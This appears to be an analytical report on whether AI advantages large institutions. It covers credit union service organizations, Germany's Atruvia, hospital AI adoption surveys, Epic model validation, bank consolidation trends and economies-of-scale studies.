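Credit unions can avoid some of these conflicts by owning the supplier. A credit union service organization (CUSO) is a company owned by one or more credit unions, and it mainly serves credit unions or their members. Some CUSOs process card payments, and others handle loans or run core software. A CUSO has less reason to overcharge its owners because its profits belong to them.

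CUSOs also partly get around the rule that credit unions cannot sell shares. A federal credit union may invest up to about 1% of its members' deposits and retained earnings in CUSOs, and lend them another 1%. For a credit union with $300 million in assets, the investment limit is nearly $3 million, so 20 credit unions of that size could invest almost $60 million in one CUSO. The CUSO can also sell shares to outside investors, which its owners cannot do. An investment in a CUSO counts as an asset, unlike money spent on software subscriptions and staff, so it reduces a credit union's net worth only if the CUSO loses money.

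In the earlier budget, the credit union spent $15,000 a year on checking suppliers and $25,000 on testing and documenting its loan model. If ten similar credit unions used the same products and had a CUSO do that work once, each would pay $4,000 instead of $40,000. The credit union's total AI cost would fall from $185,000 to $149,000, or from 6.2 basis points of assets to just under 5.0, which is about what AI saves in the threshold examples. The saving is twice what the credit union would get from a 90% cut in model prices. The real saving would be smaller, because regulators hold each credit union responsible for its own suppliers. Someone at each would still have to read the CUSO's results and check that they apply to its members.

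Banks have similar arrangements, though fewer of them. COCC, a client-owned core processor, served 3% of banks in 2022. The OCC has asked whether it should do more to help community banks develop technology through joint ventures.

Access to CUSOs has not yet brought AI services to most credit union members. In a late 2025 survey of 500 credit union executives, only 25% of credit unions offered AI chat support, and fewer offered AI for financial advice or payments (PYMNTS, *Credit Unions Meet the Member Who Wants AI Now*, 2026). Fintech companies were somewhat ahead in chat support but had no large lead in the other services. The report recommends that smaller credit unions use partnerships to catch up. Its sponsor, Velera, stands to gain from that advice because it is a payments CUSO that sells services to credit unions.

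Suppliers' accounts of shared AI can show that pooling is possible. For example, when a processor installs one fraud model for hundreds of clients, small institutions do not each need to build their own. But the accounts cannot show how often pooling is worth the cost, because suppliers publicize the projects that worked, and a credit union that drops a shared tool after a year rarely announces it. To find out, researchers would need costs and losses for every institution that a supplier approached, including those that declined or gave up.

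### Germany's Atruvia and other European groups

European cooperative banks have taken joint ownership much further. In Germany, hundreds of local cooperative banks remain legally separate but share a central bank, a national association and an information technology company, Atruvia, which they own. Atruvia runs their core banking system, much as Fiserv or Jack Henry does for American community banks.

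A common core system should make AI cheaper to install, because Atruvia can connect a tool once and make it work for every bank. If connecting an AI assistant cost a hypothetical $6 million, an equal split among 600 banks would come to $10,000 each, a quarter of what the American credit union in the budget spends on its own for data and connections. But an equal split would favor larger members. A bank with $50 million in assets would pay 2 basis points of its assets, and one with $5 billion would pay 0.02 basis points. If the banks split the bill in proportion to assets, they would all pay the same rate. A commercial supplier usually sets its own prices, but the members of a cooperative group can argue about which split is fair.

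Pooling also helps small lenders that have too few bad loans to learn from. German cooperative banks use common credit rating models built from many members' loan records. If 600 small lenders each have 43 borrowers in arrears, as the hypothetical credit union with $100 million in loans did, together they have 25,800, enough to estimate many of the fine distinctions that one small lender cannot. These models predate the current wave of AI, but the same records could train newer ones. Loan officers would still have to supply local knowledge, since a national model may contain little information about one valley's vineyards.

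In return for these savings, a member gives up some control. It has a small say in a company that serves hundreds of banks, and must wait its turn for a feature that few others need. Atruvia was formed in 2015, when two shared technology companies, Fiducia and GAD, merged, and GAD's clients then had to move to a core system based on Fiducia's. An American bank that dislikes its processor can at least threaten to switch to a rival. A German cooperative bank has a vote, but would find it very hard to leave its group's technology company and remain a normal member of the group.

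In 2016, the 106 local banks of the Dutch cooperative Rabobank merged with its central organization into a single bank with one license. Customers could still be members, but the local banks were no longer separate institutions. In France, Crédit Agricole has kept 39 separate regional banks while becoming one of Europe's largest banking groups. Its success is weak evidence about small institutions because its members together have the scale of an incumbent.

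### When a shared supplier fails

An outage at a shared supplier can also take many institutions offline at once. In September 2026, an overheated data center knocked 23 credit unions offline (Pape, 2026, *Overheated data center knocked 23 credit unions offline*). That is about one in 185 US credit unions. If Fiserv still serves 31% of US credit unions, it has about 1,300 as clients, but a single fault is unlikely to stop them all because Fiserv runs several core systems.

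Nine months before the outage, the NCUA told a federal council that it might no longer need the authority to examine vendors like the one that failed. Bank regulators already have this authority. In 2025, the OCC reminded core processors that it can examine certain services they perform for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The NCUA has no equivalent power, so credit unions depend more on their own checks of vendors.

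AI adds another layer of shared suppliers. If a fault in Google's model disabled Jack Henry's security tools, it could affect thousands of small institutions that have never signed a contract with Google. A shared loan model could also spread errors, such as wrongly treating seasonal workers as bad risks. If only one lender makes that mistake, a fishing crew can try the credit union across the street, but if both lenders use the same model, both may refuse. Owning the supplier does not remove this risk, and a group that puts all its members on one system may increase it.

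Small-bank executives want regulatory standards that account for the added risk of relying on vendors for AI, according to *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026). The ABA has proposed common standards for AI suppliers that would cover training data, validation, bias testing and security, and ICBA wants regulators to share what they already know about suppliers. Either step could spare banks some duplicate checks.

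### Models that are not on open sale

Pooling helps only when a developer is willing to sell. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual ability to exploit software flaws, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. A community bank could not simply buy a subscription. Anthropic's launch announcement for the program, Project Glasswing, named JPMorgan Chase as a partner, alongside technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft.

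Direct access would have been of limited use to most small institutions, because they do not write the software they run and usually cannot change it. They needed the companies that maintain it to have access. The launch partners included Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software that many suppliers use, so small banks could benefit indirectly from some of the repairs. Access for core processors matters more, because flaws in their systems affect many small institutions at once. FIS chose Anthropic as its AI supplier, but that does not show that FIS had Mythos Preview in April.

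On June 9, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, but a credit union with ten employees could rent it on the same day as a national bank. The selected organizations had gained access to a model of this class about two months earlier.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). During those 19 days, a bank with contracts at several AI companies could have moved its work to another provider, while a small institution that gets its AI through one core processor would have had to wait for the processor to switch providers.

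## Evidence from community hospitals

Small hospitals, like small banks, get much of their AI from the company that supplies their main software. For a hospital, that software is the electronic health record (EHR) system, which holds patients' histories, test results and prescriptions, much as a core processor's software holds a bank's accounts. Hospitals also face heavy regulation, and many small local ones operate alongside systems that run dozens of hospitals. If fixed costs hold back small institutions in general, small hospitals should lag in AI too.

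### Predictive AI by type of hospital

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their technology each year. ASTP/ONC, the technology office of the US health department, funds the survey and published two years of results in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). The paper counts both statistical models and machine learning as predictive AI, which hospitals use for tasks such as predicting missed appointments. The table shows the percentage of hospitals with predictive AI connected to their electronic health records. About half of hospitals replied in 2024, and ASTP/ONC weighted the answers to represent all of them.

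| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 66% | 71% |
| Small (fewer than 100 beds) | 53% | 59% |
| Medium (100 to 399 beds) | 75% | 80% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 90% | 96% |
| Rural | 48% | 56% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% |
| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Member of a larger system | 81% | 86% |

Every group gained between four and eight percentage points, so the gaps changed little. Large hospitals led small ones by 37 points in both years. The widest gap was between system members and independent hospitals, at 49 points in 2024.

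*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. The drop in predictive AI from 71% probably isn't meaningful, because the 2025 questions also covered AI outside the EHR, and Richwine and colleagues counted hospitals that didn't know whether they used AI as non-users, whereas ASTP/ONC had left them out. Generative AI clearly did spread fast, with the share of hospitals that had it built into the EHR rising from about 32% to 61% in a year. Its most common use was drafting a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation.

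### Is it size or membership that matters?

Larger hospitals are more likely to belong to a system, so the table cannot show whether size or system membership matters more. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a regression on 2,562 hospitals. The regression estimates how much more likely a hospital is to use AI than another that differs in one respect, such as size, but matches it in the others, such as ownership, location and EHR supplier.

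This adjustment reduced medium-sized hospitals' lead over small ones from 17 points to 3, a lead small enough that it could be due to chance. The lead of system members over independent hospitals also shrank, from 48 points to 27, but it remained the largest difference. Richwine and colleagues ran a similar regression on the 2025 survey and got similar results. The table gives the adjusted differences in percentage points.

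| Comparison | Predictive AI, 2023–2024 (Huang and colleagues) | Predictive AI, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | Generative AI, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System member vs. independent | +27 | +24 | +16 |
| Leading EHR supplier vs. others | +21 | +21 | +20 |
| Large vs. small | +15 | +14 | +9 |
| Medium vs. small | +3 (may be chance) | +6 | +3 (may be chance) |
| Critical access hospital vs. others | −8 | −8 | −3 (may be chance) |

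A 40-bed hospital that belongs to a hospital system is about 25 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than an independent 40-bed hospital with the same EHR supplier and similar finances. A 200-bed hospital is only three to six points more likely to use it than an otherwise similar 40-bed one.

The 25 points may not include all of the benefit of system membership. Hospitals that use Epic, the leading EHR supplier, are about 21 points more likely to use predictive AI than other hospitals. If a small hospital switches to Epic when it joins a system, the two differences add up to roughly 45 points, nearly the whole gap in the raw figures.

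*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) shows the importance of the supplier even more clearly. In 2024, 68% of system members were using generative AI or planned to within a year, compared with 31% of independent hospitals. Among hospitals with the same EHR supplier and the same experience of predictive AI, the difference fell to about two points and could have been chance. Adjusting for experience probably removes part of the effect of belonging to a system, because members may have gained that experience through their system. In the 2025 regression, which adjusts for the supplier but not for experience, members still led by 16 points.

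Critical access hospitals are small, mostly remote hospitals, which ASTP/ONC defines as having fewer than 25 beds and being at least 35 miles from the next hospital. They trailed other hospitals in using predictive AI but showed no detectable gap in generative AI. Richwine and colleagues suggest that generative tools depend less on well-organized records. Of the hospitals using generative tools, 85% got at least some of them from outside companies other than their EHR supplier. This fits the argument that small institutions have less trouble with AI they can rent ready-made than with AI that needs their own data. The evidence is modest because the estimates for the two technologies are close enough that the true gaps could be the same.

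All these studies use the same survey, so they do not independently confirm one another. None follows hospitals before and after they join a system, and systems may prefer to take over hospitals that are already well equipped. Some of the survey's wording can also overstate AI use by system members. The 2024 question on generative AI asked whether the "hospital or health system" used it, so a rural member could answer yes because of a project at the system's distant main hospital.

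### Does a small hospital have to merge?

The regressions suggest that a small hospital can catch up without growing, by drawing on the scale of an organization it belongs to. For small banks and credit unions, the question is whether they can belong to such an organization without being bought.

The hospital data cannot settle this, because ASTP/ONC counts a hospital as part of a system whether a central organization owns it, leases it, sponsors it or manages it under contract. If a county owned its hospital and paid a system to run it, the survey would group that hospital with ones the system had bought.

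Ten hospitals can split the cost of an AI team either by merging or by signing a contract. Common ownership matters more for getting them onto the same software. A single owner can order all ten to use one electronic health record (EHR) system, so the team connects each AI tool once. Independent hospitals have to agree on a system, and if they keep four, the team may have to connect each tool four times. Germany's cooperative banks, which jointly own their technology company, got onto the same software without merging into one bank.

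A better test would compare hospitals that a system owns with those it only manages, and with independent hospitals that pay a neighboring system for access to its EHR. If the managed hospitals used as much AI as the owned ones, hospitals could match that level by sharing resources without merging. If both other groups used less AI than the owned hospitals, the case for merging would be stronger.

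### Who checks the models?

A predictive model that works in one hospital may fail in another, so hospitals need to test it on their own patients. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues studied how many did so in 2023. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. To check for bias, a hospital might compare how often the model raises false alarms for different racial groups.

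Hospitals that belonged to a health system or had higher profit margins were more likely to test their predictive AI models for accuracy and bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that had developed their own models were also more likely to run these tests, probably because building and testing models take similar skills. About a quarter of the hospitals using models got all of them from their EHR supplier. Nong and her colleagues warned of a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the hospitals least able to test a model are also the most likely to buy it off the shelf.

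The 2024 figures support the warning. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 76% of system members had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The shares that had checked for bias were 62% and 31%. Size again made less difference: 65% of small hospitals and 74% of large ones had checked for accuracy.

The gap in accuracy checks between system members and independent hospitals grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024, mostly because members did more checks. The gap in AI use stayed about the same. Combined, the figures for use and checking show that roughly 65% of all system members both used predictive AI and checked most of it for accuracy in 2024, compared with about 15% of independent hospitals. Fewer than half of the 37% of independent hospitals that used AI had checked most of their models, which a survey of AI use alone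 would miss.

Even the members' figures may be too high, because the survey question covered checks on data from "your hospital or health system". A rural member could therefore report a model as checked when it had been tested only on city patients. Thorough checking may also slow adoption. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals which consistently did all three kinds of check in the survey (accuracy, bias and monitoring after installation) were 12 percentage points less likely to be already using generative AI, rather than planning to, than hospitals that did only one.

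### A sepsis model that did worse than advertised

Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the risk of using a model unchecked. Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals and sells them to many others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 studies that tested these models at other hospitals. It compared their AUROC scores, which measure the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect model scores 1, and a coin flip scores 0.5.

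Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. In outside tests on more than 900,000 hospital stays, the average AUC was 0.65. In one test at the University of Michigan, 6.6% of patients had sepsis, and the model caught a third of them at the chosen alarm level. For every 1,000 patients, it caught about 22 of the 66 with sepsis and raised false alarms for about 160 others.

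Across nine hospitals in a single network, the model's scores ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Differences between the hospitals' patients are one likely reason, though Patel and colleagues also mention changes over time and models fitted too closely to the original data. The hospital with the most patients had the lowest score, so small hospitals do not necessarily get the worst results. But a small hospital cannot know how well the model works on its own patients without testing it.

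A ready-made model can perform about as well in outside tests as its vendor's figures suggest, or much worse. Epic's model for spotting patients who are getting worse scored 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as Epic's own 0.80. Its model for predicting missed appointments scored 0.58 at JPS Health Network in Fort Worth, Texas, against Epic's 0.77. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports the JPS test and states that more than 142 organizations use the model.

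Epic has since released a second version of the sepsis model. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at four major health systems but still raised many false alarms and performed unevenly, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Hospitals can adjust this version to their own patients, but Epic recommends using data from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. A hospital with ten such visits a day would need more than nine years to collect that much data. Ten such hospitals could collect it together in a year, though evidence from the nine-hospital network suggests that one shared adjustment might not suit them all.

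Checking a model takes much less data than adjusting it. A hospital that treats 66 sepsis patients in a year could estimate the share the model detects with a standard error of about six percentage points, which is precise enough to notice if the model misses most of them. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, so it can check a model much sooner than a small lender, which has to wait to see which borrowers default.

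### How far hospitals resemble banks

Insurers and government programs pay for most hospital care, often at set rates, so a hospital that saves money with AI cannot easily attract patients by cutting prices, the way a bank can attract borrowers by cutting loan rates. Many small hospitals also have less to spend. More than 40% of rural hospitals operate at a loss (Scheetz, 2026, *Over 40% of rural hospitals operate at a loss*), whereas the median credit union makes a profit. In the 2025 regression, the fifth of hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to use predictive AI. Some of the apparent disadvantage of being small and rural may therefore be a shortage of money.

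Rural hospitals can also get public help that small lenders cannot. Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that the federal government's $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program is paying for AI tools, despite little evidence that they improve care in rural areas. If rural hospitals catch up over the next few years, subsidies may be the reason, so their progress would be weak evidence that a community bank could do the same with its own money.

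About two thirds of the hospitals in the 2025 survey were non-profit, a fifth belonged to state or local governments, and 13% were for-profit. Non-profit hospitals, like credit unions, cannot sell shares, but that evidently does not rule out widespread AI use. In 2024, 80% of non-profit hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 69% of for-profit hospitals. But many of those non-profits belong to large systems, so the comparison is more encouraging for a credit union with strong partners than for one on its own.

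Hospitals differ from banks most in how easily their customers can switch. A depositor can move money to a national bank by phone, but someone having a heart attack goes to the nearest emergency room, and the next hospital after a critical access hospital may be 35 miles away. A small hospital without AI may therefore keep most of its patients and give some of them worse care, while a small bank without AI could lose its customers. The hospital surveys are useful evidence on who adopts AI and who checks it, but not on how much business a small bank would lose by falling behind on AI.

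## Bank mergers and the cost advantage of size

A small bank can gain access to AI by selling itself to a larger bank, much as a small hospital can by joining a larger system. Thousands of small banks have already sold themselves for other reasons. The United States had almost 18,000 federally insured banks and savings institutions in 1984 and 4,336 at the end of 2025, an average decline of about 3.4% a year. If AI adds much to the advantage of size, it should speed up that decline or change which banks disappear.

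### Why three quarters of US banks disappeared

For most of the twentieth century, federal and state laws kept banks from expanding across state lines, and states such as Texas and Illinois barred most branches even within the state. A company that wanted ten offices there had to own ten banks. States relaxed these rules from the 1970s on, and the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 allowed banks to expand nationwide. The company could then merge its ten banks into one bank with ten branches, which reduced the number of banks in the country by nine without closing an office or removing a competitor.

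Technology may have helped to change the laws. In *What Drives Deregulation?* (1999), Kroszner and Strahan found that states where small banks were strong kept their limits on branching longer. They argue that inventions such as the cash machine had weakened local banks' hold on their customers, so the banks had less reason to defend the limits. This makes it hard to separate the effects of law and technology on the decline.

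Bank failures came in two waves, with more than 1,600 banks failing or needing federal assistance between 1980 and 1994 and 489 failing from 2008 through 2013. Failures have contributed little to the decline in the number of banks since then. Only 13 banks failed from 2020 through 2025, while the total number of banks fell by 841. Five more had failed by August 21, 2026, the most since 2023, according to *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues* (Sanneh, 2026). The fifth failure, of Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank, is expected to cost the federal insurance fund only $5.5 million.

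New banks used to replace many of those that merged or closed. Adams and Gramlich (2016), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, counted more than 100 openings a year from 1990 to 2008, but only seven in total from 2009 to 2013. They estimated that at least three quarters of the drop would have happened without any new rules, because low interest rates and a weak economy made banking unattractive, though bankers often blame regulation. In 2025, four banks opened and the total number of banks fell by 151. With 100 openings, it would have fallen by 55.

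Regulation also gives existing banks a reason to merge, since compliance takes a larger share of a small bank's budget. Technology can have the same effect, and some of the best evidence comes from credit unions. In *The Evolution of Cost-Productivity and Efficiency among US Credit Unions* (2013), Wheelock and Wilson studied the years 1989 to 2006, when credit unions were adding cards, cash machines and websites. They found that changes in technology raised the minimum cost of providing a given amount of loans and deposits at smaller credit unions. But their method may miss improvements in quality. A credit union that adds online banking without gaining deposits looks less productive, even if its members are happier.

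### Who is disappearing now

The table combines year-end counts from FDIC and NCUA.

| Year-end | Insured banks | Change | Credit unions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,002 | −3.4% | 5,099 | |
| 2021 | 4,839 | −3.3% | 4,942 | −3.1% |
| 2022 | 4,706 | −2.7% | 4,760 | −3.7% |
| 2023 | 4,587 | −2.5% | 4,604 | −3.3% |
| 2024 | 4,487 | −2.2% | 4,455 | −3.2% |
| 2025 | 4,336 | −3.4% | 4,287 | −3.8% |

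The number of banks and credit unions continued to fall in 2026. FDIC counted 4,379 banks in the third quarter of 2025, and EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026) gives 4,205 for the same quarter of 2026, 4.0% fewer. That figure is consistent with the 4,238 that FDIC (2026) announced for the second quarter. Credit unions fell 3.6%, from 4,411 in the first quarter of 2025 to 4,250 a year later, which NCUA calls consistent with the long-running trend.

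Mergers absorbed 136 banks in 2025. Most of the other banks that disappeared were sold to institutions that the FDIC does not insure, including eight in the second half of the year. These buyers are usually credit unions, which pay cash because they have no shares to offer. Credit unions are cooperatives, so part of the decline in the number of banks reflects cooperative growth.

The next table, also from FDIC data, shows where the losses fell.

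| Bank's assets | Banks in 2020 | Banks in 2025 | Share of all bank assets, 2020 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 946 | 572 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 3,129 | 2,712 | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 776 | 900 | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| $10 billion to $250 billion | 138 | 136 | 29.1% | 25.3% |
| Over $250 billion | 13 | 16 | 56.2% | 60.3% |

The number of banks with less than $10 billion in assets fell by 14% in five years, but their share of the industry's assets fell only from 14.8% to 14.3%. Their average size grew by 30%, partly through inflation and partly because small banks bought one another. Some banks left the smallest group, those with less than $100 million, just by growing. A bank with $90 million in 2020 that grew 3% a year would have passed $100 million by 2024.

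The largest banks' share rose by almost five percentage points in three years, from 55.4% in 2022. This is not necessarily an effect of AI, because the group also grew from 13 banks to 16. Three banks that cross the $250 billion line add at least $750 billion to the group's total, enough to account for about three of the five points even if no customer changes banks.

The share of banks absorbed by mergers in 2025 fell and then rose with bank size. It was about 5% for banks with less than $100 million in assets, 2.4% for those with $100 million to $1 billion, and 3.4% for those with $1 billion to $10 billion. The rate was 5.6% for banks with $10 billion to $250 billion, though only eight banks of that size were absorbed. High fixed costs could explain the sales of the smallest banks, but they are a weaker explanation for the sale of a bank with $50 billion in assets, which can afford its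 own AI staff.

Credit unions' assets grew by 32% from 2020 to 2025, while banks' assets grew by 15%, so credit unions' share of the combined total rose from 7.8% to 8.8%. The typical credit union has seen little of this growth. Total credit union membership rose by 2.5 million in the year to March 2026, but NCUA reports that membership fell by 0.5% at the median credit union. More than half of the credit unions that lost members had less than $50 million in assets.

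Total membership can rise while the median credit union loses members, because members are so unevenly spread across credit unions. Suppose four credit unions have 2,000 members each and a fifth has 200,000. If each of the four loses 10 members and the fifth gains 4,000, total membership rises by almost 2% even though four of the five shrink. Mergers widen this gap, since a large credit union that absorbs a small one gains all of the small one's members at once.

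### Is AI visible in these numbers?

The numbers of banks and credit unions have fallen about as fast since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as they did before it. The number of banks fell by 3.1% a year in the three years to the end of 2022 and by 3.0% a year from then until September 2026. The number of credit unions fell by 3.4% a year both from 2020 to 2022 and from 2022 to 2025.

The number of banks fell at a steady rate on average, but the decline slowed in 2023 and 2024 and then sped up, which interest rates help to explain. Rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, so older bonds with low interest payments lost value. A bank that holds such bonds to maturity may not have to deduct the loss from its capital, but accounting rules require anyone who buys the bank to record them at market value. Suppose a bank has $50 million in capital and holds bonds on its books at $100 million that would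 sell for $85 million. A buyer would get only $35 million in capital, before tax adjustments, and would therefore offer less for the bank.

Across the industry, these paper losses fell from $684 billion in the third quarter of 2023, according to EconoTimes, to $306 billion by the end of 2025, according to the FDIC. Federal regulators also made mergers easier to approve in 2025. The smaller losses and easier approvals would both have led to more mergers even without AI. Paper losses rose again to $486 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so mergers may slow again, but a slowdown would not be evidence that AI had saved small banks.

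A break in the trend would not show that AI was the cause, and the lack of a break is weak evidence that AI has had no effect. If AI raised the rate of decline by half a percentage point, about 21 more banks would disappear each year, which would be hard to detect because the yearly loss already varied between 100 and 175 from 2020 to 2025. AI could also push some small banks to sell while helping others to stay independent, which would leave the total unchanged. And a bank whose board decided in 2025 that it could not keep up might need until 2026 or 2027 to find a buyer, win approval and close the sale.

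Profits are another place to look. If AI were already cutting costs mainly at the largest banks, their returns should have pulled ahead.

| Bank's assets | Return on assets, 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 0.84% | 0.87% | 1.02% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 1.18% | 1.11% | 1.23% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.29% | 1.07% | 1.25% |
| $10 billion to $250 billion | 1.25% | 1.14% | 1.25% |
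| Over $250 billion | 1.01% | 1.12% | 1.17% |

In the FDIC figures, returns rose by 16 basis points at the largest banks between 2022 and 2025, and by 18 at the smallest. The banks in between had smaller changes. Interest rates moved all these numbers by more than AI plausibly could. The smallest group's average also rises whenever a weaker bank is sold and leaves the group, even if none of the remaining banks improve.

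Bank employment fell by 0.2% in 2025 while assets grew by 4.8%. These figures would probably look much the same without AI, because inflation raises the dollar value of assets and mergers eliminate duplicate jobs. They are therefore weak evidence that AI let the same staff handle more business.

Researchers could learn more from comparing banks that received AI at different times than from the national count. Most small banks chose their core processor years ago, for reasons unrelated to AI. If one processor gives its clients an AI lending tool two years before its rivals do, researchers could check whether those clients are then less likely to sell, although clients of different processors may also differ in other ways.

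### Technology as a stated reason to merge

Executives were using technology to justify mergers before generative AI existed. When BB&T and SunTrust announced their merger in February 2019, SunTrust's chief executive, William Rogers, said that it would speed up their investment in technology. The two banks promised $1.6 billion in annual cost savings by 2022, and they completed the deal in December 2019 under the name Truist. In 2023 Truist announced another $750 million in cost cuts. The second program suggests that size alone had not lowered the bank's costs as much as its managers wanted, though it does not prove that the first program failed.

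Such statements show which arguments executives expect to work. The law requires regulators to consider a merger's benefits to the community, so banks write their applications partly to persuade, and better technology sounds more appealing than branch closures. Shareholders want to hear about savings. Executives also have personal reasons to merge, since managers of larger banks usually earn more and those who leave may receive large payments.

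BB&T and SunTrust each had more than $200 billion in assets, so their reasons for merging are weak evidence of why a community bank would sell. The owner of a bank with $150 million in assets may be selling because they are 70 and have no successor, but may tell the local newspaper about the cost of technology because that is easier to discuss than retirement.

Credit union mergers leave a more systematic record, because a credit union that plans to merge into another must usually tell its members why and ask them to vote. It must also disclose certain payments its managers will receive from the deal. The NCUA sorts mergers by reason, and the most common category is "expanded services", which could mean a better app, more branches or a wider choice of mortgages. Other categories include poor finances and trouble finding officials. A small credit union with excellent software may still have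 to merge if its volunteer treasurer resigns and cannot be replaced.

### How large must a bank be to have low costs?

Economists measure economies of scale by how much a bank's costs rise when it produces more. If a bank doubles its loans and other services and its costs rise by 93%, its average cost falls by 3.5%. Studies consistently find that very small banks have higher average costs, but they differ on the size at which growth stops lowering them.

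*Community Bank Efficiency and Economies of Scale*, an FDIC study (Jacewitz and Kupiec, 2012), compared community banks with similar lending specialties. Banks achieved most of the cost savings from size by the time they had $100 million to $300 million in assets, depending on their specialty. On that evidence, a $300 million bank would save little by merging.

The most efficient size for a community bank seems to have grown. In *Economies of Scale in Community Banks* (2020), Jacewitz, Kravitz and Shoukry estimated that the loan portfolio with the lowest average cost grew from about $350 million in 2000 to $3.3 billion in 2019. Even so, a bank achieved 90% of the possible cost savings by the time it had $300 million in loans. The efficient size grew largely because interest costs and loan losses fell at larger community banks, which is evidence against expensive computers being the main reason.

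*Do Big Banks Have Lower Operating Costs?* (Kovner, Vickery and Zhou, 2014), a New York Fed study of bank holding companies, found that larger companies had lower operating costs, excluding interest, relative to their assets or income. A company with 10% more assets had costs about 0.3% to 0.6% lower by this measure, or roughly 2% to 4% lower for each doubling in size. The study found no size at which this advantage stopped. The advantage was especially strong for pay, information technology and corporate overhead, where AI is most likely to affect costs.

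Wheelock and Wilson (2018) similarly found in *The Evolution of Scale Economies in US Banking* that a high percentage of banks in both 2006 and 2015, including most of the ten largest, could have lowered their average cost by growing. A standard cost study fits one formula to every bank, so thousands of small banks influence its estimate for the few giants. Wheelock and Wilson instead estimated costs at each size mainly from banks of similar size, so their estimates for the giants rely on very few banks.

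*Are Credit Unions Too Small?* (2011) used the same approach and found economies of scale at credit unions of every size. It predicted further consolidation, and the number of credit unions has fallen by about half since 2006, the last year in its data. The prediction was right, but consolidation was already under way, and the same result would have followed if that trend had simply continued.

Hughes and Mester (2013) argue in *Who Said Large Banks Don't Experience Scale Economies?* that many studies miss the gains from size because they ignore risk. A bank with a million loans in 50 states is safer than one with a thousand loans in one county, since a local drought cannot ruin it. Its managers can use that safety to make riskier loans, which bring in more income but also need more monitoring. Studies that ignore risk measure only the extra cost. When Hughes and Mester allowed for managers'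 choices about risk, they found substantial economies of scale that increased with bank size. Their results depend on a model of what managers want, which nobody can observe directly.

Some of a giant bank's cost advantage may be a subsidy. Lenders who expect the government to rescue the bank will accept a lower interest rate, which cuts its costs without making it more efficient. Hughes and Mester tested for this by estimating their model without the largest banks and still found economies of scale. Kovner and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they exclude interest from costs.

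### Why the answer depends on what a bank produces

In the FDIC accounts for 2025, the cost advantage of size depends heavily on how output is measured. The table gives annual operating cost, excluding interest and loan losses, per $100 of assets, of loans and of revenue.

| Bank's assets | Cost per $100 of assets | Cost per $100 of loans | Cost per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | $4.12 | $7.33 | $75.88 |
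| $100 million to $1 billion | $3.18 | $4.79 | $66.24 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $2.74 | $3.90 | $59.17 |
| $10 billion to $250 billion | $2.85 | $4.49 | $57.16 |
| Over $250 billion | $2.19 | $4.98 | $53.23 |

Costs fall relative to revenue with each step up in bank size, as Kovner and colleagues would expect. But costs relative to loans are lowest at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets, and are slightly higher at the largest banks than at those with less than $1 billion.

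Each of the three measures distorts the comparison somewhat. The largest banks hold 44% of their assets as loans, compared with 66% at banks with $100 million to $1 billion. A billion dollars in government bonds needs far fewer staff than a billion dollars in loans to restaurants, so the largest banks look cheap per dollar of assets. They also run trading desks and manage other people's investments, which makes them look expensive per dollar of loans. Revenue captures all these activities, but overcharging customers also raises revenue, which makes a bank look more efficient. Credit card lenders, whose operating costs are about $7.57 per $100 of assets, probably explain part of the bump in costs at banks with $10 billion to $250 billion.

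The table also overstates how much growth itself lowers costs, because well-managed banks tend both to have low costs and to grow. The formal studies adjust for some differences between banks, but they cannot fully adjust for management quality.

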